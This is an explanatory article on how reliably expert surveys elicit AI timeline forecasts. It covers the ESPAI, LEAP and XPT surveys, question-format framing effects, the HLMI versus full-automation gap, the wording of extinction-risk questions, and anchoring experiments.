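# How reliably experts can turn their beliefs about AI timelines into numbers

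## What experts are asked to do when they put a number on AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, most often the point at which machines can do everything that human workers do. Researchers have tried to derive such dates from explicit models, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists median dates from these models ranging from 2052 to beyond 3000. The usual alternative is to survey people who know the field, which researchers have done since at least 2009. These surveys rely on elicitation, a set procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a probability, a date or a range.

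The answers reach a large audience. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs one of the biggest of these surveys, and its *FAQ* on methods reports that the first edition was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. A headline date may reflect what experts believe, as readers naturally assume, but it may also depend a good deal on how the question was worded, what form the answers had to take, and how thousands of answers were combined into one year. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by randomising the wording, running laboratory experiments, repeating surveys and scoring forecasts against events.

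### Three surveys

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey goes to researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. In 2022, 738 authors from two conferences responded. In October 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 authors from six venues, offered each $50, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Most questions go to a random subset of respondents, so most results are based on fewer people than these totals. AI Impacts' FAQ still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the forecast dates from 2023 are the latest from ESPAI.

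The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, started it in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of its superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

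The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) dealt mainly with catastrophes. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 generalists on existential risk among its participants. They estimated, among other things, the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was about eight times as high, at 3%.

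### From a belief to a curve

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. One traditional way to interpret this number is as a bet. Someone who gives a 0.3 probability to a milestone arriving by 2035 should consider it fair to risk $3 to gain $7 if it does. Because the number describes a person's belief about the world, two experts can give different numbers without either having made a calculation error.

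Forecasting a milestone with no fixed date takes a series of probabilities. These form a cumulative curve, which shows the probability a person gives to the milestone having arrived by each year. The curve can never fall, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. It can level off below 100% if the person thinks the milestone might never come. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, if it ever does.

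Some respondents break the rule that the curve cannot fall. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 participants, about 7% of those who took the timing questions, because the probabilities were lower for later years. They discarded another 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to exactly 100, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those people had probably divided 100% among the three dates instead of giving the probability that the event would happen by each date.

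No survey can ask for a complete curve, so the ESPAI team asks each person for three points on it, using one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, the team names three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the respondent gives the probability of the milestone by each. In the fixed-probabilities format, the team names 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent gives the number of years until the milestone's probability reaches each level. The team randomly assigns each person one format for the whole survey. For the main question about human-level AI, the longest horizon is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early edition, which the team has kept so that the editions stay comparable. To produce a published curve, analysts fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregate the distributions. Adamczewski notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts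 of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps require judgements.

The milestone has two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists once machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could replace every surgeon counts even if no hospital has bought one.

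The two questions are set up slightly differently. Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question are not told this, and they first estimate dates for the automation of four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver. The 2023 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, although one would expect the two milestones to arrive at about the same time, since occupations consist of tasks.

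### One belief, six answers

An invented respondent shows what the two formats demand. She thinks HLMI is 20 years away at the median, and that in every year that begins without it, the chance of its arriving is the same. The chance that HLMI is still missing must then halve every 20 years, so her probability of arrival within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20)

which works out at about 3.4% a year. Ten years is half of one halving period, and the chance that HLMI is still missing at that point is the square root of one half, about 71%. That leaves 29% for its having arrived. Forty years is two halvings, which leaves a 25% chance that it is missing and 75% that it has come. For the other format she runs the formula backwards: she needs the *t* at which the chance that HLMI is missing has dropped to 90%, and the *t* at which it has dropped to 10%.

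| Format | What the survey team names | Her coherent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10 years | 29% |
| Fixed years | 20 years | 50% |
| Fixed years | 40 years | 75% |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | about 3 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 50% | 20 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% | about 66 years |

All six answers lie on one curve. If she holds this belief and can express it, an analyst will recover the same curve from her answers whichever format she is assigned.

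Experts need not believe in a constant yearly chance. A researcher who expects a long build-up and then a breakthrough would give less than 29% at ten years and more than 75% at forty, and both formats should still yield that researcher's curve. Because respondents are assigned a format at random, the two groups in a large survey hold much the same mix of beliefs, and their pooled curves should nearly coincide. But in 2023 the fixed-years group's median date for HLMI was twice as far in the future as the other group's.

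The example also suggests where errors might start, because 10% and 90% answers of 3 and 66 years look lopsided around a median of 20, and few people would reach them without a calculation. A respondent who thinks "20 years, give or take 10" will write down quite different answers, and may not notice that they describe a different belief.

### Validity, reliability and accuracy

People who call survey forecasts unreliable can mean that the forecasts lack validity, reliability or accuracy. A forecast is valid if the number expresses what the person believes, reliable if the person would give the same number again without new information, and accurate if it matches events.

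A respondent who always reads "feasible" as "in wide use" will give the same late date every time, so the answer is perfectly reliable but invalid. An answer can also be reliable and valid but inaccurate, as when an expert believes in 2030, says so each time, and is wrong. Averages of many noisy guesses, however, are sometimes close to the truth. This is one reason Grace and colleagues still see value in pooling respondents' answers, though they acknowledge signs that the respondents are not accurate forecasters. For AI timelines, accuracy is harder to test than reliability or validity, because the milestones are still in the future and no single outcome can refute a forecast of 30%. Researchers have to collect many forecasts and check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, a match known as calibration.

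A few words in a survey question can change what the experts' answers measure. In one of its first surveys, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and the white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. A forum writer called titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panelists had instead estimated what share of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description. A footnote described a third task, estimating the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

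The three quantities differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to call progress rapid with 90% probability if it is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. A reader who took 36% as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by about 13 percentage points.

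The institute corrected its wording. It also had a fair reason for asking the question indirectly. Nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people in 2030 still disagree about whether it happened, but a panel's votes can be counted. The indirect question let the researchers test accuracy but made the answers less valid. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said he misread the question, and there is no way of knowing how many others did.

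### Is there a belief to report?

So far we have assumed that the respondent already holds a belief and only has to report it accurately. On this view she *retrieves* the number, and the survey works like a measurement. The errors are misunderstandings and slips, which better wording and larger samples should reduce.

The rival view is that experts construct the answer when they are asked. A respondent has read papers, watched systems improve and heard colleagues argue, but none of that comes with a date. Asked for a year, she puts one together from whatever is in mind, including the time horizons and examples in the question and the question that came before it. If this view is right, there is no true number for a better procedure to uncover. Two careful procedures can lead the same person to two different dates, and averaging them only gives a compromise between the procedures.

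Many respondents plausibly construct their answers while taking the survey. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed, and the team estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. AI Impacts tested its questions by having trial respondents think aloud as they answered, which is a good way to catch misreadings but can't give people a considered opinion if they lack one. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote rationales that averaged 92 words. These experts may construct their answers just as much, though with more care.

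Perhaps the most likely case is that both views are partly right. A researcher may firmly believe that HLMI is decades away, neither two years nor two centuries, and improvise any more precise answer. Rewording the question would then change the exact year she gives but not her rough estimate. If the retrieval view is correct, rewording the question without changing its meaning should not shift the average answer of a large group at all. Randomised experiments can test that prediction.

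### How far the numbers spread in 2026

LEAP's latest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from its eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

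The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% and, on the same condition, a 50% chance by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two more waves by early July, but its summaries, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, contain no new AGI date.

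The 2050 date applies only within the 80% of cases in which the panel comes to agree at all, so it doesn't mean that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. A single person who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only around 2057, by linear interpolation between the dates given. The two medians need not belong to the same person, so this is an illustration and not a LEAP result. The date is also for the panel's agreement that AGI has arrived, which may come later than AGI itself. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and a decade of disagreement over whether it has arrived should answer 2055.

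The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, and disagreement between experts adds to it. Across the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within individuals and 51% to differences between them. For example, when asked about sales revenue from new drugs on the US market in 2040, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of it, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

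The closeness of ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI and LEAP's 2050 for AGI is poor evidence that the two groups believe the same thing. HLMI includes physical work, unlike LEAP's AGI. The ESPAI date comes from an average of fitted curves and does not assume that HLMI ever arrives. The LEAP date is the median of answers that do assume arrival and that forecast what a panel will accept. The ESPAI respondents also answered two and a half years earlier. Some of these differences make the date earlier and others make it later.

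## Randomised wording in surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI and LEAP differ in so many ways that nobody can say which one caused the difference in their dates. Comparisons within ESPAI are easier to interpret because the survey randomly assigns each researcher a version of a question. If researchers give different answers to two versions that ask for the same thing, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from the wording or format alone.

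### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2023, 837 researchers answered the HLMI question in the fixed-years format and 875 in the fixed-probabilities format. Grace and colleagues report that the averaged fixed-probabilities curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the fixed-years curve reached it after 34 years, in 2057.

This gap is already present in the raw answers Adamczewski tabulated, so the curve fitting did not create it. The table presents each group's median answers as points on a curve.

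| Chance that HLMI has arrived | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 30% | 20 years | no question |
| 50% | 40 years | 20 years |
| 90% | no question | 50 years |

The fixed-years date is exactly twice as far away at both 10% and 50%. The medians also allow a strict test without a curve. If half of a group think HLMI will reach a 50% chance within 20 years, those same people must give it at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If both groups had the same mix of beliefs, the fixed-years group's median answer for 20 years should have been 50%, but it was 30%.

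Each group's answers look sensible on their own. The fixed-probabilities group answered 5, 20 and 50 years, close to the 3, 20 and 66 years of the invented respondent for whom the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 20 years. The fixed-years group answered 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years, close to the 16%, 29% and 50% that someone with a halving period of 40 years would give.

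The effect of question format is evidence against the view that researchers retrieve a date they already hold. It is weaker evidence against the view that they hold a rough belief and improvise the rest. The answers still amount to "some decades away" when the format changes, and they vary more between researchers than between formats. The middle 70% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point anywhere from 7 to 50 years away.

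It is less clear why fixed years should push the date later. Part of the reason may be that the fixed-probabilities format makes it awkward to express doubt that HLMI will ever come. Respondents could type "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, but hardly anyone did. The mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 people would produce. Yet anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives should have typed "never" for the 90% point. In the fixed-years format, they can express that doubt by entering low probabilities. But such doubt would mostly affect the upper part of the curve, and the formats already disagree at 10%.

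The wording effect appeared in the first edition, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The median respondent gave 40 years when asked how long until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing (the fixed-probabilities format), but 30% when asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years (the fixed-years format). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, called the two formats "logically equivalent" but reported that respondents did not treat them that way in the survey or in pilot studies. Their regression, which adjusts for region, seniority, gender and citations, implies that the fixed-probabilities format brought a researcher's HLMI date about 29% closer, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 1% to 49%).

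### Is the effect the same for jobs and narrow tasks?

For FAOL, the effect runs in the same direction but looks proportionally smaller. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave medians of 40, 70 and 100 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years group gave medians of 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. The medians can be compared directly only at 10%, which the first group put at 40 years and the second at 50. The ratio is 1.25, against 2 for HLMI, although the difference in years is larger (ten instead of five). The groups can't be compared at 50% because the fixed-years questions stop at 50 years, for which the median answer was only 10%.

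The effect also appears in questions about single occupations. In 2023, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% by then.

The results are more mixed for the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. For 15 of them, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away. If the wording made no difference, the fixed-years group's median probability at ten years would have been 50% for these tasks. It was lower for seven, exactly 50% for five and higher for three. The samples were small, with as few as 24 people judging a task across both formats, and ten years and 50% are both convenient round answers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if researchers have firmer views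 about tasks close to their own work than about HLMI.

### The gap between tasks and jobs

The format effect is much smaller than the difference between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The table gives the years in which the averaged curves reached 50%.

| Edition | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

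In every edition of the survey, respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades earlier than full automation of labour (FAOL). The order is as odd as the size of the gap, because jobs consist of tasks and HLMI should therefore come no earlier than FAOL, as AI Impacts noted in 2016.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears within each question format, so the mix of formats can't be the cause. In 2023, respondents given a fixed probability of 50% gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Respondents given a fixed period of 20 years gave a median probability of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In the 2016 survey, the corresponding medians were 40 and 90 years, which is the same 50-year gap, and the median probabilities were 10% and 0.01%.

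Respondents were randomly assigned one of the questions, so something about the questions produced the gap. But unlike the two formats, the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap. Still, the available figures make some explanations look much more plausible than others.

AI researchers don't expect manual jobs to be automated last, as they should if they think of a task as something a computer does and an occupation as something that needs hands. In 2016 the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave a 50% chance of automating surgeons within 30 years and AI researchers within 50. In 2023 the team asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with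 49.

A better version of this explanation is that "task" may suggest something narrow with a clear end, while a job also includes deciding what needs doing and being responsible for the result. Research and management involve a lot of such work, which fits with respondents listing them among the last jobs to be automated. The list would also fit if respondents thought their own kind of work was especially hard to automate.

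The HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science, but the FAOL question did not, so FAOL respondents could factor in wars, pandemics or a halt to research. For this difference alone to lower the 20-year probability from 30% to 2%, a typical researcher would have to believe there was a 93% chance that a disruption would stop progress before FAOL could arrive (0.30 × 0.07 is about 0.02). Someone who believed that would be unlikely to give retail sales a 90% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years, which was the median fixed-years answer in the same block of questions. The instruction may explain a little of the gap, but it can't explain most of it.

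Before answering the FAOL question, respondents date four particular occupations, then name and date a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated. In 2016 the median fixed-probabilities answers were 50, 100 and 200 years for that last job, and 50, 90 and 200 years for FAOL. Respondents seem to have used their date for the hardest job as their date for FAOL, which is logical, because all jobs are automatable only once the last one is.

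HLMI respondents got no such prompt to look for the hardest task. A bias in the other direction, with easy narrow tasks making HLMI seem close, is unlikely to explain the gap. It was already 77 years in 2016, when the HLMI question came before the narrow tasks.

Respondents may read "every task" in the HLMI definition as "more or less everything". In the 2016 survey's fixed-probabilities format, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years, but the median for routinely proving publishable mathematical theorems, one of the tasks HLMI has to cover, was 50 years. This is weak evidence because the theorem figure comes from very few people.

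The last two explanations are compatible and fit the evidence best. Together, they suggest that people read "all" loosely until something makes them think of a hard case. If so, the FAOL answers follow the definition more closely, but they aren't necessarily better forecasts, because dwelling on the job that is hardest to automate may lead people to overestimate how long automating it will take.

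In a third set of questions, the ESPAI team asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's pace in a straight line gave a median of 19 years in 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But only half of the projections reach human level within 19 years, so the result supports the HLMI date only if "every task" does not have to wait for the slowest areas, which is the same question that divides HLMI from FAOL.

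### Data that could separate the explanations

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, and some of the explanations make predictions that analysts could check there:

- If physical work matters, people who named a manual job as the last to go should give later FAOL dates than people who named a desk job.
- If respondents carry over the date of the hardest job, each person's FAOL date should closely track the date for the job that she named herself.
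- If examples shape what "every task" means to people, HLMI dates should depend on which four narrow tasks a respondent happened to draw, at least wherever the tasks came before the HLMI question. Chance picked the tasks, so this would be a proper experiment.

Respondents' comments may also help. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) followed the FAOL question with two text boxes, one for how the respondent had interpreted the questions and one for which considerations had mattered. Someone who was thinking of adoption instead of feasibility, or of robots' hands, could have said so there.

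None of this would isolate the effect of the instruction about undisrupted science or of asking about jobs first, because every FAOL respondent went without the instruction and saw the jobs. That would take a new randomisation, in which half of the FAOL group get the instruction and, independently, half skip straight to the final question. It would be an easy addition to a survey of this size. Until someone runs it, there is no good reason to treat one date as real and the other as distorted, and Adamczewski pools the two.

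### Three ways to ask about extinction

Some changes of wording move the answers less. The ESPAI team gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares come from Grace and colleagues.

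| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. Grace and colleagues consider the similar answers robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk.

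That conclusion seems fair, but the stability is less impressive than it looks, because the questions describe different events and a coherent respondent should not give the same answer to each. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet both the median and the mean were higher for loss of control. Adding a 100-year limit also narrows the event, but it lowered the mean by only about two points.

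The medians might also stay the same for more mundane reasons. All three versions ask for a single percentage and share most of their wording. Many people who think a risk is small but real will type 5 or 10, so the median can stay at one of these common answers even when other answers change. The share of people giving at least 10% did change, from 41% to 51%. The ESPAI team did not vary the answer format here, but in an experiment with the public, a format that included examples of low odds changed estimates of AI risk by several orders of magnitude.

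The team found a clearer case of no effect when it asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. A random half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example of such research, about detecting and reducing bias in AI models. Across 1,329 answers on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more", the example made no detectable difference (p = 0.56). To answer this question, respondents only had to say which way they leaned, which many people can do without working out a number.

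### The same two formats in other experiments

A survey on a different subject found no clear effect from asking about fixed years. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They randomised the same two formats and fitted a curve to each person's answers. The dates at which the curves reached 50% did not differ significantly between the formats (p = 0.88).

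The raw medians don't agree very well. With fixed probabilities, the median researcher gave 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. With fixed dates, the medians were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. By the strict test from above, the fixed-dates answer for 2100 should have been 90%. For 2034, the fixed-dates answer was higher than the 18% given by a straight line between the fixed-probabilities answers for 2030 and 2050. So fixed dates made the curve flatter, with more probability early on and less by the end of the century. The test for a difference compared the rank order of people's dates, which can miss an effect that spreads the dates out in both directions.

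A likely cause of the shortfall in 2100 is that respondents in the fixed-probabilities format could not choose "never". Dreksler and colleagues point out that this may have made their dates too early. When they asked directly, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the mean was 29%. Researchers who put that chance above 10% could not truthfully name a year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 90%.

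The surveys do not give analysts a standard correction for wording, because the size of the effect seems to depend on the topic and perhaps on the years chosen. Asking about fixed years doubled the forecast time to HLMI and added a quarter to the forecast time to a 10% chance of FAOL. For subjective experience, it changed the shape of the curve more than its middle.

Some evidence from outside AI shows which format people handle better. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that asked people about uncertain quantities in two ways. In one method, the researchers fixed a probability, shown as the colored sector of a disc called a probability wheel, and participants compared the quantity with the wheel until they arrived at a value. In the other, the researchers fixed the value and participants arrived at a probability,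 much as in the fixed-years format. Fixing the value had a "slight but consistent" advantage. Answers were more accurate and more often in a logically possible order, and most participants preferred the method.

This is weak evidence for the later HLMI date, because comparing chances step by step is quite different from typing three numbers into an online form. Hundreds of ESPAI answers were discarded because respondents typed probabilities in an impossible order.

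### What a random draw can settle

Because the format was assigned at random, the survey shows that it moved the averaged 50% date for HLMI by 17 years. But each researcher saw only one format, which the team chose to avoid confusing people, so the survey can't show how many researchers contradict themselves. Nearly everyone might shift by a factor of two, or half might not shift at all while the rest shift enormously. To find out, a survey would have to give the same people both formats some time apart.

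Randomising the wording does not show which format's answers are closer to what researchers believe. A survey could show respondents the two curves their answers imply and ask which they endorse, but if they form their answers on the spot, they may just form a third. Adamczewski raises the possibility that expert opinion here is "undefined or unstable", in which case there is no better version to find. In their 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues saw no clear guidance on which format leads to more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two, and later editions have done the same. The resulting estimate of 2047 lies between the two formats' estimates of 2040 and 2057, and it would have been different if the team had assigned two thirds of the respondents to one format.

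Trends in survey forecasts are safer to rely on than the forecasts themselves if the questions stay the same, because any bias from the wording remains but stays roughly constant. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of the data from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is not directly comparable with ESPAI because Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. To find out which question format is more accurate, researchers have to check forecasts whose dates have already passed.

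## Experiments on anchors and answer scales

In both formats of the HLMI question, respondents see years or probabilities before they give their estimates. Seeing a number first can pull an estimate towards it, even when the number is obviously irrelevant. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, for half a century, mostly on topics far from AI.

### Wheels, dice and prison sentences

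Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

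Anchoring replicates well. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions in the Many Labs project, which had 6,344 participants in 36 samples. For one question, they told some participants that Mount Everest is taller than 2,000 feet and others that it is shorter than 45,500 feet, then asked for its height. Both statements are true but don't help in estimating the height. All four questions produced strong anchoring.

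Anchors can sway experts as well as people guessing at something they don't know, such as the height of Everest. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) describes a study in which judges considered a crime after hearing a demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. Those who heard the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, even though a computer science student was playing the prosecutor. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals produced the demand themselves by throwing dice loaded to total 3 or 9. Their sentences averaged about 5 months after a 3 and about 8 months after a 9. Expertise and experience did not reduce the effect.

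A common measure of anchoring is the gap between people's answers after a high anchor and after a low one, divided by the gap between the two anchors. It is 0% if people ignore the anchor and 100% if their answers move as far as the anchor does.

| Estimate | Anchors | Gap between answers | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members | 10 and 65 | 20 points | 36% |
| Sentence after a student's demand | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months | about 36% |
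| Sentence after throwing dice | 3 and 9 months | about 3 months | about 50% |

The legal professionals still chose sentences within a range that suited the crime, and the dice only affected where in that range they landed. A defence lawyer can reply to a high demand with a low one, but according to Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, such counter-anchors do little to weaken the main anchor. Adding a low example to a survey question probably won't cancel out the effect of a high one either.

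Anchors also affect forecasts. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant saw one of 51 random anchors between 0% and 100%. The anchors affected participants' estimates of the chance of a recession, but the effect had decayed by the time of a later survey of the same people.

### What an anchor does to someone who already has a view

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until the answer seems acceptable, and so usually stop too soon. If so, experts' knowledge should make them less susceptible to anchors. A researcher who finds any date from 2035 to 2060 plausible might stop near 2035 after starting from 2027, and near 2060 after starting from 2100. If the plausible range is only 2040 to 2045, the anchor can shift the answer by five years at most. A researcher who already has a date in mind doesn't need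 to start from the anchor.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed that anchors work through memory. To judge whether an anchor could be right, people look for evidence that fits it, and they still have this evidence in mind when they make their own estimate. In the legal experiments, Englich and colleagues found that incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low one. A researcher who has just considered HLMI within ten years may remember how quickly language models improved, while one who has just considered fifty years may think of robots that still can't clean a kitchen. If this explanation is right, expertise gives little protection, because an expert knows plenty of evidence for either anchor. Asking for reasons against the anchor should also weaken its effect.

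Frederick and Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor can change how people use the answer scale without changing their beliefs. Someone who thinks HLMI is "a long way off" may answer "30 years" if the anchor was 10 years and "80 years" if it was 200. This can happen even if her opinion is firm, as long as it isn't numerical to begin with. But her comparisons between events should be stable, so if she expects HLMI to arrive after a cure for Alzheimer's disease, she should still expect that whichever anchor she saw.

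All three processes could operate at once, but they have different implications for whether experts have a belief to report. Insufficient adjustment is consistent with experts having a rough belief and improvising a date. With selective memory, the survey briefly changes the belief itself. If only the use of the scale changes, the belief is stable but the survey fails to capture it.

Some of the best evidence on how anchors affect people who already have a view comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts made an estimate on their own, then estimated again when shown an AI system's recommendation. Their final answers gave only slightly more weight to their own first judgment than to the recommendation, and time pressure increased the recommendation's influence. Unlike a random anchor, an AI recommendation may contain real information,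 so some of this shift could have been sensible.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most striking result of this kind for AI risk comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside XPT. The 912 respondents, college graduates recruited online, gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 5% figure looks ordinary beside the medians in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts.

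The institute then returned to the same group with a different question, first showing them ten events with known probabilities. These ranged from a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than the group's earlier answer, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower.

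The new numbers are hard to believe as estimates. If humanity had a 1 in 15 million chance of dying out every 78 years (the time from 2022 to 2100), it would survive for more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. Few participants can have meant that, so their answers are weak evidence that the public thinks extinction is almost impossible and that percentages had hidden this.

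Both medians fall just beyond the rarest event on the list, which suggests that the list influenced people's answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed a further test in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several participants gave the lowest number still on the list. Karger said these participants might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that the risk is very low.

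If they meant the latter, they were ranking extinction among the examples and taking a number from the bottom of the list. This is close to Frederick and Mochon's account, in which people express a belief differently without changing the belief itself. Selective memory explains the result less well, because facts about coins and lightning are not evidence about AI.

### Separating the format from the examples

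In the follow-up, participants had to answer in the form "1 in X" and also saw examples of rare events. Varying the two independently would require four groups.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | the institute's original question | the same events, with lightning at about 0.0003% |
| Answer as "1 in X" | an empty box for X | the institute's follow-up |

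The institute's comparison covers the top left and bottom right cells. Testing the other two would show how much each change affects answers on its own. Each group should be new people assigned at random, because the institute's participants had already answered once and may have taken the second question as a hint that their first answers were wrong. One reader in the online discussion of the institute's announcement suggested also testing a list of mostly common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the "1 in X" format matters more than the examples, answers should stay low with that list too.

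Readers of the announcement disagreed about which change mattered more, the format or the rare examples. One argued that the format would be enough, because odds make people think of lotteries while percentages make them think of elections. Another expected the examples to have the larger effect.

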